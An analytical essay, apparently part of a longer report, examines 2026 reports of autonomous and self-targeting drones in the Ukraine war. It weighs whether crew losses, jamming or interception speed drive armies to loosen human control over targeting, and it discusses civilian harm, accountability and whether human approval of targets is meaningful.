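Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A manufacturer gains publicity from such a story, which is a reason to doubt it, but Kokhanovskyy was also describing something that Ukraine's rules now forbid, which makes his account more credible. The account should be taken seriously, but there is too little evidence to treat it as established.

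Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One academic quoted by Tom's Hardware concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That is possible, but the ministry's ban, the cost or the danger to Ukrainian troops would explain the decision just as well. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

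### Russia's self-targeting drones

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a small, fixed-wing Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. It said Russia was using the drone mainly around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. The V2U shows that Russia had this capability more than a year before the 2026 attacks. It is weaker evidence of how Russia used the capability, because analysis of captured parts seldom shows who or what chose a particular target.

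The evidence is better for the Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026 one crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station. Once it was close, the drone selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

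Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from the wreckage of this drone and others. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six were flying together, and none was transmitting. Ukrainian officials could also read the drones' unencrypted software, and said it showed which kinds of target they had been trained to recognise. The missing antennas are especially strong evidence, because nobody could have steered the drone by radio without them. The drone's intended target is less certain, because the drone never reached it.

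*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) overstates the autonomy of the Molniya drone it describes. People chose the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, so the drone had far less freedom than one that searches an area for an hour. It was still an autonomous weapon in a narrow sense, because software chose which object to hit without human involvement.

Sources disagree about the scale of its use. The radio specialist Beskrestnov said three days before the strike that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian site DSnews (2026). Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that Russia had been testing them there since May. Defenders could see a few waves of drones as a mass attack even if Russia considered them a test.

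The daytime attacks on Kyiv in early December may also have been tests. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska, counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over 48 hours and argues that Russia was using the city to calibrate AI guidance. Russia may also have wanted to disrupt working life or tire air defence crews. If Luzghin is right, Russia was collecting data for future weapons, a motive that has little to do with crew losses.

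### Reports from the front in autumn 2026

The news in September was that Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 had tested drones that could detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously, and had recommended systems from six of the seven companies for purchase. The source, OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations*, is an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents. It calls the drones autonomous but does not say whether a person still approved each target.

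Front-line reports are similarly ambiguous. In October Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, ran a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". A soldier in the report says AI can detect a target a kilometre away, even when the pilot cannot see it, and mark it with a square. The square helps someone watching a screen, so that example still involves an operator.

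Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, the drones can recognise a target, lock on to it and strike it with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Whether they count as autonomous weapons depends on whether the pilot has already picked the target. In August, experts said they knew of no confirmed use of autonomous weapons against people, and these reports do not clearly establish one.

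McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones had not yet arrived but that hundreds to thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. This is consistent with Steckler's forecast that American forces will have many cheap piloted drones and few costly autonomous ones. Ukraine has funded 9 million drones for 2026, according to Kryzhanivska, so even 5,000 autonomous ones would be less than 0.1% of the total.

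Steckler's forecast depends on autonomy staying expensive. The $100 computers suggest that it may not, at least for drones with simple targets. Steckler also wrote in August that every uncrewed system still needed a pilot, but evidence from Zaporizhzhia that became public two weeks later shows that this claim was too strong.

### Attrition, jamming or speed

Jamming and the speed of interception would push armies towards autonomy even if they lost no crews. The three causes predict different things.

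| Main cause | Where self-targeting should spread first | What should reduce the demand for it |
|---|---|---|
| Crew losses | Sectors where crews die fastest, even if links are good | Piloting from a safe distance |
| Jamming | Places where radio links break | Fibre-optic cables, terminal guidance, better radios |
| Speed | Air defence, even with safe crews and good links | Slower attackers or more warning time |

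The evidence on interceptors best fits the explanation that militaries relax human control to gain speed. Varenikova (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, reported in June that AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, an interceptor designed to attack incoming drones without a person approving each attack. Danger to crews is a poor explanation, because many interceptor crews work far from the trenches. Jamming may also contribute, because Ukraine tested interceptors with autonomous guidance in Kharkiv region during electronic warfare, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*.

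Jamming explains the loosening of human control over strikes on ground targets better than attrition does. Terminal guidance spread because control links break near the target, and the Molniya could reach a defended city without any link. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect, which would make it attractive even to an army with plenty of pilots.

Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that attrition is not the main reason militaries relax human control. Their cables can lead enemy soldiers back to the crews, so an army that cared most about protecting its crews would have been slow to adopt these drones. Both armies adopted them anyway, keeping pilots connected to the drones at some risk to the pilots.

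Links can also fail for commercial reasons. In November, speed limits on Starshield, the military counterpart of the Starlink satellite network, disrupted Ukrainian helicopter crews and jet interceptors hunting Shaheds. Kryzhanivska writes that after three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed. Such failures give an army a reason to want drones that work without a link, even when the enemy hasn't killed any pilots or jammed any signals.

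Separating these causes properly would require monthly records, by sector, of crew losses, jamming and the share of strikes in which software chose the target. If two sectors had similar jamming, but one lost far more crews and let software choose targets much more often, attrition would be the likelier cause. Records of the settings crews choose when their link is good would be just as useful, because a crew that lets software choose targets even then is not doing so because of jamming. Neither army publishes its crew losses, so outsiders can't run this comparison.

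Attrition may also relax human control indirectly. An army short of pilots gives each one more drones, as Lasar's Group does with its bombers, so each target gets less of the pilot's attention. Losses also create political support for machines. In a July poll cited by Kramer, 72% of Ukrainians opposed the dismissal of Fedorov, who argues that robots should do the fighting wherever possible. They may have had other reasons to support him, but his promise to spare soldiers probably helped.

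### Lives on both sides of the approval

Requiring a person to approve each interception can lead to more deaths. Suppose 500 drones attack in one night, and 20% get through with individual approval but only 15% with supervised software. The software would stop 25 more drones, and if one in ten of those would have killed someone, the approval rule would lead to two or three more deaths that night. These figures are invented, but the Cipher Brief makes the same argument about mass attacks. However, the interceptors might hit friendly aircraft, so the argument for supervised software is strongest where those aircraft stay out of the area.

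Some experts extend the argument to attacks on ground targets. Kramer reports their view that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. Whether this would save civilians depends on what the AI weapon replaces. A drone that checks its target before striking may well be safer for them than a shell fired at the same street. The drone is harder to defend if it replaces a pilot who would have called off the attack, or if it leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

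Human control has not prevented heavy civilian casualties in Ukraine. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, about 2.2 times as many casualties as in 2024. People flew nearly all of these drones and could see on camera what they were about to hit, but this protects civilians only if the pilot and the commander want to spare them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity.

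Software carries out its programmers' intentions, so these figures do not show that it would do better. Local air defence officials say Russia aimed the Molniyas at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. Flawless recognition would have made the attack on the petrol station more accurate but no more lawful. The error added to the danger, because the drone failed to reach its target and exploded beside people.

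Cheap weapons make such errors easier for an army to accept. A commander who fires a $3 million missile at the wrong target has wasted something the army cannot soon replace, which gives commanders a selfish but useful reason to check. With a $400 drone, the army loses $400 of equipment, and the rest of the harm falls on the people who were there, who may be civilians or, as in Bondar's example, the army's own soldiers.

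### Who answers for a drone without a link

Commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use. Small Wars Journal points out that when software selects the target, responsibility may be harder to divide among the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state. A drone without a data link may leave no operator log or video. In the Bakhmut test, the people who launched the drones had to work out afterwards what the drones had hit.

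The Molniyas left evidence because some failed to explode and Ukrainian officials could read their software. Investigators cannot count on reading the next version, since Russia could encrypt it. They also cannot tell from the wreckage which officer chose a petrol station as a target.

An army could record that decision without any link by saving, before launch, the name of the officer who approved the mission, the search area, the types of target and the time limit. The Cipher Brief similarly calls for armies to document what commanders ask their systems to do, so that responsibility does not rest on an operator's last click. Such records would help an army investigate its own mistakes, but they would do little for victims if the army kept them secret, as Russia probably would.

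### Is the human check already an illusion?

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He thinks operators almost always face pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He argues that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and is right, but that an operator who disagrees and is right ultimately changes nothing. On this view, an army loses very little by removing the human check.

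High attrition does create pressure to relax human control, especially for people who review long lists of targets. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to the Cipher Brief, and people still validate the targets. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may approve whatever the software shows them, and says this has already happened in Gaza.

An army needs few people to check 12,000 targets a week. At one minute each, the work takes 200 hours, or five people working full time. At ten minutes each, it takes 50 people, a tiny share of the roughly 80,000 Ukrainians who work in drone operations. Targets arrive in bursts, so the army would need more staff at busy times. Even so, an army that lets analysts approve targets without looking at them does so mostly by choice, not because it lacks the staff.

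Hoskins's argument also applies better to an analyst than to an FPV pilot, because the pilot sees the target directly, whereas the analyst starts from the software's output. The human check is not an illusion when an operator rightly overrules the software and spares the person it was about to attack, as with the Ukrainian soldier it had classified as Russian.

The Cipher Brief suggests that armies test whether a check works by recording how often people overrule the software and treating approval rates near 100% under heavy workloads as a warning. A high rate could also mean that the software is usually right, so an army would need to add known errors to the list and see whether analysts catch them. If they catch none, Hoskins is right about that unit, and its commanders can cut the workload or admit that the software is making the decisions.

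### Which controls have loosened

Control has loosened most against other drones and least against people.

| Target | Control that people have given up | How established it is | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming drones | Choosing and approving each target, in some systems | Combat use, but most interceptors still have pilots | Speed |
| Vehicles and soldiers, with terminal guidance | Steering, and stopping the attack if the link breaks | Widespread | Jamming |
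| Fixed sites such as petrol stations | Choosing the exact object to hit | Russian attacks with wreckage as evidence, and Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Probably jamming |
| Vehicles and soldiers anywhere in an area | Choosing the target | One unconfirmed test, the V2U and ambiguous reports | Unclear |

Attrition better explains other changes, such as supply robots, remote pilots and one person running several bombers, which protect people or reduce the number needed but still leave the choice of target to a person. Attrition explains little of the change in air defence and probably only part of the change in ground attack. Its effect is most likely to appear in the last row of the table, because an army that runs out of pilots has the most to gain from a drone that searches alone.

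The next real test of whether attrition pushes militaries to relax human control will be how units use the systems that Ukraine's defence ministry recommended in September. Armies can already use cable, remote piloting and terminal guidance to cope with many broken links and threats to crews without letting software choose whom to attack. If units with those options still switch their drones to self-targeting, and do so most where they are losing the most crews, the evidence that attrition drives the change will be much stronger than it is now.
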